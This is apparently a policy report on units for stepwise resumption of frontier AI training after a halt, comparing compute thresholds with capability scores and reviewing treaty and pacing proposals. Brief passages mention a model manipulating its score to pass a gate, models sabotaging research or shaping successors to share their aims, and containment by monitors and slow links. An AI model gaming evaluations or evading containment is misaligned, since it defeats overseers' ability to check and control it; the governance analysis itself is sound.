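# Capability scores instead of compute as the unit for resuming frontier AI training in steps

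## Why does the unit matter when training resumes after a halt?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers train them by using a computer to pass huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly change those numbers until the network performs well. A halt is an agreed stop to training models more capable than existing ones. People could keep using existing models during a halt. Governments might want a halt to gain time for safety research or to set up inspections, and many would presumably want it to end at some point.

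States could end a halt in steps. A step is one permitted increase after the halt, followed by a review before the next. The gate consists of the tests and the decision between one step and the next. Steps are a precaution, because if trouble appears at a slightly higher level of capability, it is better to discover it there than several levels up. Steps that are too large lose this benefit, while very small ones give impatient states a reason to leave the agreement.

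Negotiators have to write down how large each step is, and for that they need a unit. "A modest increase" would not work, because each side would read "modest" in its own favour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, points to older arms control treaties as precedent in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement. Kilotons were a good unit because the size of the explosion was close to what the parties feared, but AI has no unit that good.

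### Three candidate units

Most proposals measure training in raw FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the computer works. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9e20 operations (1.9 times ten to the twentieth power) in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 5e26 FLOP would keep 100,000 of those chips busy for about half a year. The largest runs have probably passed 1e26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

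Effective compute is raw FLOP multiplied by a factor for how much algorithms and data have improved since a reference date. If a developer now needs 1e25 FLOP to reach the same capabilities that took 3e25 FLOP a year ago, then 1e25 FLOP today counts as 3e25 FLOP in last year's terms.

A capability score is a number that summarises how well a model does on a defined set of tasks under defined test conditions, regardless of the computation used. It may come from one benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or problems, or it may be a capability index, which is a single figure estimated from many benchmarks. *AI software progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the organisation's Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. If training resumed in steps measured this way, each step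 would allow the score to rise by a set number of points.

### The case for counting operations

The fullest defence of compute comes from work on domestic regulation. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator can calculate training compute cheaply, estimate it before training starts, and have an outsider such as a cloud provider check it without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also a rough guide to risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. For a given design, a developer who uses less compute to stay under a limit also ends up with a weaker model.

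The Institute for Law and AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes many of the same points. It adds that no developer can train a model without compute, and that a high limit does not affect universities and small firms because runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars.

A compute limit has large advantages for an agreement between rivals. If the limit is 1e27 FLOP, a developer knows before spending anything whether a planned run is legal, and inspectors who can count chips and hours can work out afterwards whether the run stayed within the limit.

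Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits training by compute. It bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs (further training of a model after its main run) above 1e23 FLOP, a limit aimed mainly at models that predate the agreement. Runs above 1e22 FLOP, about a week of computing on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, need prior approval and monitoring. Because chips can do arithmetic faster at lower precision, the draft counts either the total operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A technical body can propose new limits, and its director can impose urgent ones, which lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to them. The draft was written for a halt that could last decades, not for a stepwise return, but it shows how a treaty could word a FLOP rule. The drafters would have preferred to limit capability, but they chose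 compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The regulators' case for compute is hard to carry over to steps, because both defences support compute as a first filter. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its filter at 1e26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set one at 1e25. A developer who crossed the line had to notify the authorities and run tests, among other duties. Heim and Koessler write that compute alone should generally not settle which safety measures a model needs, and the Institute for Law and AI's article calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A filter does little damage if it catches a few harmless models. More depends on the FLOP figure when it defines a step, because it then determines how far capability may rise before anyone looks again.

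### Why compute and capability come apart

Even if every developer obeys a fixed FLOP limit, the models they can legally build will become more capable, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, through cleaner data or better network designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that the limit has to come down over time, and that dangerous training may eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

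A halt makes this problem worse than it is under ordinary regulation. Large runs stop, but unless the agreement also restricts research, people keep testing ideas in small experiments. The first large run after the halt then uses all the accumulated improvements at once. The MIRI drafters restrict research on AI algorithms for this reason, though they know how unwelcome the restriction is.

The way developers train models has also changed. They first pre-train a language model to predict text, then refine it in post-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually took around 1% as much. They acknowledged that post-training could still improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers have since adopted reasoning training, a form of post-training that rewards a model for working through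 hard problems at length.

A 2025 article from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter examined how reasoning training changed the link between compute and capability. It compared GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model believed to be built from it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The article argues that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI does not publish these compute figures, so the comparison relies on informed guesses. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition also rose, from 10% to 71%, during reasoning training that used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

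The clearest example is GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, unlike every earlier numbered GPT, probably took less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had found that reasoning techniques could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and it had neither the time nor the spare chips to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included.

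Measured capability, by contrast, rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the index's numbers differ. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 in its high setting scored 2.65. The best available models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so the gap was equal to about a year of frontier progress. An agreement based on raw FLOP would have counted GPT-5 as a step down.

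Training compute totals usually leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the usual count includes only the small model's training run. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. Developers also use models to write training data and to grade other models' answers. A treaty could count these uses too, but an operation used for grading does not add the same amount of capability as one used for pre-training, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between them.

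A model can also become more capable after training, with no change in its training FLOP. A reasoning model does better if it can work longer on a question, and any model does better with a web browser or a place to test its code. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it tools.

Compute is still a useful measure, and Epoch AI does not claim otherwise. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers who spend the most on computation, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Over several years and several factors of ten, more compute still means more capability. But a step in a cautious agreement might only double compute, and other influences on capability can easily have a larger effect than a doubling.

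### How fast efficiency improves

Effective compute would adjust raw FLOP for better algorithms and data, but no one knows how large the adjustment should be. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP, though much harder to measure, and estimates published since then support their view.

The most commonly quoted estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that developers needed half as much pre-training compute to reach the same performance after every 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 months to 14.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed GPQA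 Diamond score. After excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that estimate is 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses threefold, then multiplies it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher spending to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

Estimates that take in recent models run higher. Ho and colleagues fitted a simple equation,

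C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training FLOP, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the FLOP needed for a fixed score fall by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To find k they needed models that differed in size but not in recipe, and they had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168 and the yearly rise in b was 0.297, which gives about sixfold. The answer moves a great deal with k, however. The slope from Llama 2 gives fourfold a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the whole range, with statistical error, runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold. Each generation had four models. A treaty that took its conversion factor from this method would be relying on twelve models from one company.

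MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. Its author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each capability level with the least compute. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels. His overall estimate for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews most of this literature, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

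These rates come from years when developers were scaling up freely, and they might differ in a halt year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. A decade of progress that earlier work had put at 22,000-fold might amount to only 20-fold at 1e16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards. If so, no single factor converts raw FLOP into effective compute, and part of the gain would appear only when developers scaled up again, during the step itself. The experiments were small, and Epoch AI points out that projecting the results to large runs means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

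Distillation biases the MIRI figures in the other direction. It helps a developer reach a level that a larger model has already reached, but it cannot by itself take a developer past the best existing model. To the extent that the figures reflect distillation, they overstate the gain from the first step beyond the old frontier.

### One halt, three steps

Suppose the last model permitted before a one-year halt used 5e26 FLOP. During the halt, algorithms improve threefold, which is the low end of the usual estimates.

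If the agreement lets developers double raw compute from the old model's 5e26 FLOP, the next model may use 1e27 FLOP. Each operation now achieves as much as three did before the halt, so the run's effective compute is 3e27 FLOP in pre-halt terms, six times the old model's.

Suppose the last model before the halt used 5e26 FLOP, and algorithms became three times as efficient during the halt. If the agreement lets developers double effective compute, the next model is allowed 1e27 FLOP in pre-halt terms, or about 3.3e26 raw FLOP with the better algorithms. It must therefore use at least a third less computation than the last model, which is odd to explain to a parliament but follows from the definition of effective compute.

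Everything here hangs on the assumed improvement. With other values from the literature the same two rules come out like this:

| Efficiency gain during the halt | Doubling raw FLOP multiplies effective compute by | Doubling effective compute permits raw FLOP of |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 | 3.3e26 |
| 6× | 12 | 1.7e26 |
| 10× | 20 | 1e26 |
| 20× | 40 | 5e25 |
| 60× | 120 | 1.7e25 |

If the limit is set in raw FLOP, everyone can agree that the developer kept to it, but nobody knows how much more capable the model will be. Effective compute also accounts for algorithmic progress, so states would have to negotiate how much progress there has been, and a state that wants a bigger run has an incentive to argue that algorithms have barely improved.

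The equation from Ho and colleagues can be used to roughly convert effective compute into capability. With their average slope, a sixfold rise in effective compute adds about 0.30 to a model's score, or between six and seven months of progress at the pre-halt pace of 0.55 a year. A doubling adds about 0.12, or two and a half months. If the halt year had brought a tenfold improvement, the raw FLOP rule would allow about eleven months of progress in one step. These conversions are at least as uncertain as k, and they leave out whatever the developer gains from tools or longer running time.

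With a capability step, the agreement instead fixes the permitted rise in the score, say 0.12 on this scale, and leaves both compute figures open. A developer with excellent post-training might achieve that rise with 2e26 FLOP and a less skilled one might need 1e27, and both would be within the rules. The unit is attractive because the permitted score would be the same whether algorithms improved threefold or thirtyfold during the halt. The disadvantage is that the developer has to aim for a score it can only forecast, and inspectors have to trust an examination where they could otherwise have counted chips.

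Whether that trade is worth making depends on four criteria. The first is whether a developer can tell before training if a run will break the limit, since this makes a limit much more useful. Raw FLOP does best on this criterion. The second is how much the test behind a score can miss. The third is how easily a developer, or the model itself, could manipulate the figure to get through a gate. The fourth is acceptability, because the United States and China, which have their own laboratories and little trust in each other, would both have to accept the result.

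## Who has proposed limits set by capability, and what did they propose?

Few people have proposed limiting AI by what models can do, and most of them were not mainly thinking about how to end a halt. Together they have still worked out several parts a stepwise agreement would need. Some propose a maximum level of capability, some a level that triggers further action, and some a limit on how fast capability can increase.

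A capability ceiling is the highest score a model may have. Suppose the best existing model scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an agreement sets a ceiling of 170. A developer who builds a model that scores 172 has broken the agreement. A trigger is a score that requires action, usually a pause and a review. If 170 is a trigger instead of a ceiling, the developer hasn't broken the agreement yet, but must now stop and let others examine the model. A speed limit restricts how fast scores may rise, for example by four points a year. It would permit a score of 170 next year and 174 the year after, even if nobody had checked that 170 was safe.

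Resuming in steps requires a ceiling that rises only after a review has gone well. A ceiling that rises every January regardless of what reviewers find limits only the pace of development. A trigger with no ceiling above it sets the point at which developers must stop, but doesn't limit how far past that point a single training run may land.

### A failed test as the trigger

The oldest of these proposals, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), would make the discovery of a dangerous capability the trigger for a pause. Companies test their models for such capabilities. If a model turns out to have one, its developer pauses certain research and development work, and other developers hear of the result and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and the companies restart only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

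Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who makes the companies comply. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily and face public pressure if they refuse. In another, they agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In a third, one auditor tests the models of several companies, all of which pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett see competition law as a major obstacle, because rivals who agree to stop work together can look like a cartel. It would be less of an obstacle to a treaty, since governments can change their own competition law.

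A trigger's great practical advantage is that nobody has to predict a model's abilities in advance, because the pause begins after a test has found them. But by then the model exists, and someone could steal it or misuse it. A trigger also doesn't limit how much more capable a model may become between tests. If a company tests only at the end of a very large run, the model may already be well past the dangerous level when it first fails. Steps would reduce this problem by limiting the gain in capability between tests.

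The conditions for restarting also depend on whether the precautions are good enough for the capability that the test found, rather than on a permitted rise in a score. A company with excellent safeguards could therefore go on to a much stronger model, while one with poor safeguards would stay where it was.

### A ceiling that two countries raise together

*AI 2040: Plan A* comes closest of the published proposals to resuming training in steps. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) ends in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* is also a scenario, but it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

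Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the clearest short account of the ceiling. Alexander is a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario's text, though he speaks only for himself. According to him, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

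From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models in these data centres under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, dates this near-total pause to around 2035. Alexander describes a plan to stay at that level for roughly ten years and use the AI systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe, although in the scenario the pause ends in about 2040.

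Plan A sets its upper limit at the most capable systems its designers think people could contain, which are those at the level of top experts. Such systems are close enough to present ones that today's safety methods might still mostly work. If those methods fail, Alexander writes, guarded data centres should still contain the systems. Their outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything it did. Nobody involved expects these measures to contain a superintelligence. Most other proposals give a less definite reason for their ceiling.

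Alexander also gives three reasons to raise the ceiling. First, arms control agreements do not last forever. By his count, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If the parties do nothing with that time, they may end up back where they began. Second, better chips and algorithms will make any limit on training harder to enforce over time. Third, a country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips could use them to train a dangerous military AI in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade, so the legal models need to be well ahead by then. The review expresses less confidence in this estimate because it depends on a guess about how much compute a secret project would need.

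These arguments give a rough pace for going from today's models to top-expert level in under ten years, but they do not divide that progress into steps. Neither Alexander nor the review gives a unit for the ceiling or says how far it would rise at a time. Alexander also does not explain what would happen to a model that came out of training above the ceiling. Plan A implies steps, since two governments can hardly raise a shared limit continuously, but a negotiator would have to supply the numbers.

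The decision to raise the ceiling is similarly informal. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other country's companies are doing, because the plan requires AI research to be public. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it should be banned. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this episode, objects that nations would want a settled procedure before signing.

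The episode also shows a problem with any ceiling. The American regulators worry because safety reviews depend on studying a model before its release, and a model that picks up new abilities afterwards makes such reviews worthless. A capability score would become worthless for the same reason. A model that scored 169 when it was tested and kept learning might be at 175 six months later, with no new training run for anyone to inspect. An agreement that used a ceiling would have to ban continual learning, as the scenario does, or retest models at intervals.

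Plan A also contains speed limits. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the plan's first principle as a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Under the ban, progress would continue at roughly its historical pace. The review quotes another limit from the scenario, under which the production of robots and computing power can grow no more than fourfold a year.

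Fourfold growth a year is still very fast. If training runs grew in line with chip production, the equation from Ho and colleagues implies that a fourfold rise in compute would add about 0.23 to a model's score. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the total would be about 0.42, or three quarters of the pre-halt pace of 0.55. The cap on production would therefore slow progress only moderately unless something else slowed algorithmic progress. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, the plan's defenders reply that it makes serious efforts to do so. Critics there want it to go further and restrict what researchers may publish, which would undo the openness that lets each country check on the other.

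### Limiting the models that do the research

The AI Futures Project soon followed its earlier ideas with *How to pace the US frontier*, a more modest set of four options for the United States alone. It published them in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The organisation warned that it had worked out the options in less than a week.

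The post defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. This is a speed limit measured in capability, but only one of the post's four options limits the capability of particular models. That limit applies to the models that companies use for AI research, not to the ones they train. The other three options are a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and a maximum level of risk.

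In the simplest version, a company could do AI research only with the help of models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The alternative is to allow only models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project prefers the age limit, and the only reason it gives is that the index version is more complicated. That is a reasonable objection, because the company's records show when a run finished, while a score depends on tests that someone has to choose, run and defend. Under an age limit, newer models also become eligible as they get older, without any official having to approve them.

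An age limit can be roughly translated into a score. If frontier progress continues at 0.55 a year on the scale from Ho and colleagues, a nine-month limit would keep the models doing the research about 0.41 behind the newest ones, which is nearly three quarters of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If progress became twice as fast, the lag would be about 0.83. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the rule slows development most when development is fastest and hardly matters if AI research never speeds up. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself might therefore accept the rule.

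The lag would also delay the point at which a model is clever enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give outsiders some warning of what the next generation of research tools could do.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could do this with some practice. It would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but is prepared to drop the exemptions if companies abuse them.

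For a return from a halt, however, the age version has a serious gap that the post does not discuss. After a year-long halt, every existing model would be more than nine months old, so companies could use all of them for research on the first day. The rule would have no effect until they trained a new model. A limit written as a score would still apply. This case is plausible because the post suggests starting with a temporary pause and then moving to one of the other options.

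Neither version would limit the size of a step, because a company could obey the rule and still train a model far above the old frontier, so long as it used older models to do the work. But the rule could be a useful addition to a ceiling. If reviews came less than nine months apart, the model from one step could not help build the model for the next, and people would have some time to study each new model before it became a research tool.

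The post also contains a trigger. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin by the time companies reach what it calls Automated Coder, the point at which they would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They admit that waiting for this milestone is dangerous, because AI may have passed more dangerous ones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. Any trigger that depends on a description has this problem. A published score on a fixed test leaves less to argue about, although people can still argue about the test.

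### Breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 starts with the violator, whereas all the limits above concern how capable the legal models are. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time was how long Iran would need to get from its permitted activities to a nuclear weapon. The deal was designed to make this at least a year, which was supposed to be long enough for others to notice and respond.

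For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one. The proposal counts a model as gravely dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The ceiling is the highest capability that still leaves enough breakout time. A model may be harmless in itself and still be above the ceiling, because a violator starting from it could build a dangerous model too quickly.

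Existing models make a great difference to that start because researchers use them to build better ones. Each better model speeds up work on its successor, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich the next kilogram. Each equal increase in capability therefore takes a violator less time than the one before, so the first rises in the ceiling reduce breakout time the most.

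Some invented numbers show how this would affect steps. Suppose the dangerous level is 40 points above the present ceiling on some index. A violator would need 24 months for the first ten points, and half as long for each ten after that:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 = 45 months.

If the agreement raised its ceiling on the index three times, by ten points each time, the steps would have very different consequences. The first would let the violator skip the first 24 months, cutting breakout time to 21 months. The second would leave 9 months, and the third only 3.

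The proposal asks for a breakout time of two to three years, partly because estimates will be wrong. If the parties aim for three years and actually have one, they still have time to react, whereas an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. In the example, a two-year minimum would leave 21 months to spare, so the ceiling could rise by just under nine points, in one step or several. A rule about breakout time can therefore set a definite limit on a step, if people accept its assumptions.

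The permitted rise depends heavily on those assumptions. If the violator were a third faster than expected, it would shrink from nearly nine points to about five. If the violator were twice as fast as expected, breakout time would already be below two years, and the ceiling would have to fall slightly.

The proposal allows the ceiling to fall as well as rise, for instance if someone publishes a much more efficient training method or releases a powerful model that anyone can download. To lower it, the authorities would order developers to destroy the parameters of their most capable models. They could instead leave the ceiling where it is and reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold, since a violator with fewer chips makes slower progress. The ceiling could fall at the very start. The proposal assumes that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at present rates, so a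 breakout time of two or three years might mean giving up some of the best models already in use.

A government seems unlikely to respond to a changed estimate by destroying a model that its companies and ministries use every day. The estimate would also be much less certain than the estimate of Iran's breakout time. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. For AI, the parties would have to agree on where the danger begins and how fast a hidden team could work, and experts differ widely about both. Even within the small AI Futures Project, median forecasts for Automated Coder differ by up to three years, which is as long as the breakout time the proposal is meant to guarantee.

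Breakout time is a useful check on the other proposals. Plan A already relies on a version of it, in the estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade. This is much longer than two or three years because the project would have few chips and would have to keep them hidden. A country that openly left the agreement would have far more chips. Under Plan A the stock of chips keeps growing while the ceiling stays fixed, so such a country's breakout time would shrink every year. The AI Futures Project recognises this danger, known in the field as "dry tinder", and proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses.

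### What is still missing

None of these proposals, as their designers or reviewers describe them, fixes how far capability may rise in one step. Most do contain a number, but it is a number for something else:

| Proposal | Main kind of limit | Number it offers | What a stepwise agreement would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Trigger | None | A limit on how far capability may rise between tests |
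| Plan A | Ceiling, with speed limits | At most fourfold growth a year in computing production | A score for the ceiling and the size of each rise |
| Limit on research models | Speed limit | Nine months | A ceiling on newly trained models |
| Breakout time | Ceiling that can rise or fall | Two to three years | An agreed danger level and an agreed estimate of a violator's speed |

Negotiators could also postpone the choice of unit. In a June 2026 proposal, Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new body would write the conditions for ending the halt. States could then sign before agreeing on a unit, which might be the only way to get a halt quickly. But the body would still have to choose between compute and capability, and do so by a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the parties would have to either extend the halt or resume without any conditions, and a state keen to resume would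 have little reason to help the body finish on time.

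## How can a permitted gain in capability be written as a number?

If a treaty allowed the next model to "score three points higher", the parties would have to agree on which tests count, what a point is, which model the three points are measured from, and how certain the testers must be. Two published measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon, could supply most of these definitions, though neither was designed for a treaty. The time horizon expresses capability as a length of human working time. The parties could also set separate limits on the abilities they fear most, such as helping with biological weapons.

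### A general index

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A model that gets 80% on an easy test may be weaker than one that gets 20% on a hard test, and few models take all the same tests. Ho and colleagues built their common scale much as examiners do when students have sat different papers. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted one equation to all of them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

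Here C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. As C rises above D, it climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, and the slope α sets how fast it climbs. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the scores. The search needs no information about training compute or release dates.

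The current index keeps this curve but uses a statistical method that also gives a range of plausible values for each score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming with a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope separates models better, but over a narrower range of capability.

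The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between C and D matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave them unchanged. Two values therefore have to be fixed by choice. For its published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

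Epoch AI fits the index to all its data together, so new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI calls these shifts slight and says it may revisit the two anchors. Such changes are fine for research, but they could move a legal limit. Suppose the ceiling is 161, and new data increase the estimated underlying distance between the two anchor models by 10%. Every model above GPT-5 then moves closer to GPT-5's fixed score of 150. A model that used to score 162.1 now scores 161, so the ceiling has risen by more than a point on the old scale without any negotiation.

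The anchors also need an exact description. In the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how the index would be re-based over time. The reply gave 150 as the score for GPT-5 in its medium setting and outlined a "rough plan" for later benchmarks. A later table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists 150 as the score for GPT-5 in its high setting.

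An agreement could avoid most of this by freezing the benchmark list, the difficulties and the slopes for the length of a step, so that only the new model's capability has to be estimated. Epoch AI already does something similar when it calculates versions of the index for single subjects. The benchmark list would still need careful negotiation, because it affects the score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double the weight of its questions.

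### A step of three points

Suppose the best model before the halt scores 158, and the ceiling for the next step is 161. These are invented figures, somewhat below the best scores of September 2026. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15. The old model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (158 − 160))) = 43%,

and a model exactly at the ceiling would be expected to get 54%. That is a visible difference. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 130, the expected score rises only from 98.5% to 99.1%. If this easier benchmark has 200 questions, the whole permitted step amounts to about one more correct answer, which could easily be luck.

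*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a choice for test designers. They can write a thousand questions of similar difficulty, which gives precise results for models near that level and almost no information about others, or they can spread the difficulty widely and get noisier results over a longer range. For a single step, questions of similar difficulty are better if the designers know roughly where the ceiling will be.

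If a benchmark's slope is 0.15, a model's expected score stays between 10% and 90% while its capability is within about 15 points of the benchmark's difficulty. At the recent frontier pace of about 15 points a year, such a benchmark is useful for two years at most. Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. A test authority with a similar rule would need to keep adding harder tests.

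At the same pace, a three-point step equals about ten weeks of pre-halt progress. Many people would call that cautious, but it is small compared with the measurement errors.

Suppose a measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and testers must be 95% confident that a model's true score is no higher than 161. They then need a guard band, a margin below the limit to allow for error, which for a one-sided test is 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points. The new model must therefore score 158.5 or less, which reduces the three-point step to half a point, or less than two weeks of progress at the earlier trend.

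A guard band this wide would fail many models that comply with the agreement. A model whose true score is 160 complies, but it would pass only about one time in six. If the parties dropped the guard band and compared the measured score with 161, that model would usually pass, but so would a quarter of models whose true score is 162. Negotiators would have to decide whether it is worse to fail compliant models or to pass non-compliant ones.

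A standard error of 1.5 may be too low. Epoch AI's table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6. If that is a 90% range, like the ones in the current method, the standard error is about 1.8 and the guard band uses up all three points.

Better testing could shrink the band. Getting it down to one point would require a standard error of about 0.6, which takes roughly six times as many independent questions. More questions reduce only random error, not the error that arises if the whole set favours one style of model. Giving the old and new models the same tests under the same conditions would also help, because some errors would affect both scores and cancel out. The other remedy is a larger step. With a step of eight points and a standard error of 1.5, a developer could use more than five of those points, but eight points are about six months of progress.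 The developer also needs room for error in its own forecast.

### Time horizon

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3 this was about 110 minutes.

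No model succeeds at every task under its horizon and fails at every task over it, so METR fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one for the capability index, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while in the index it is estimated from the models' scores.

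Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, with logarithms to base 2 and β equal to 0.6. The curve gives it a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task and 23% on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve could be much more reliable on short tasks. A rule would therefore have to state the success rate at which the horizon is measured, and perhaps use two rates.

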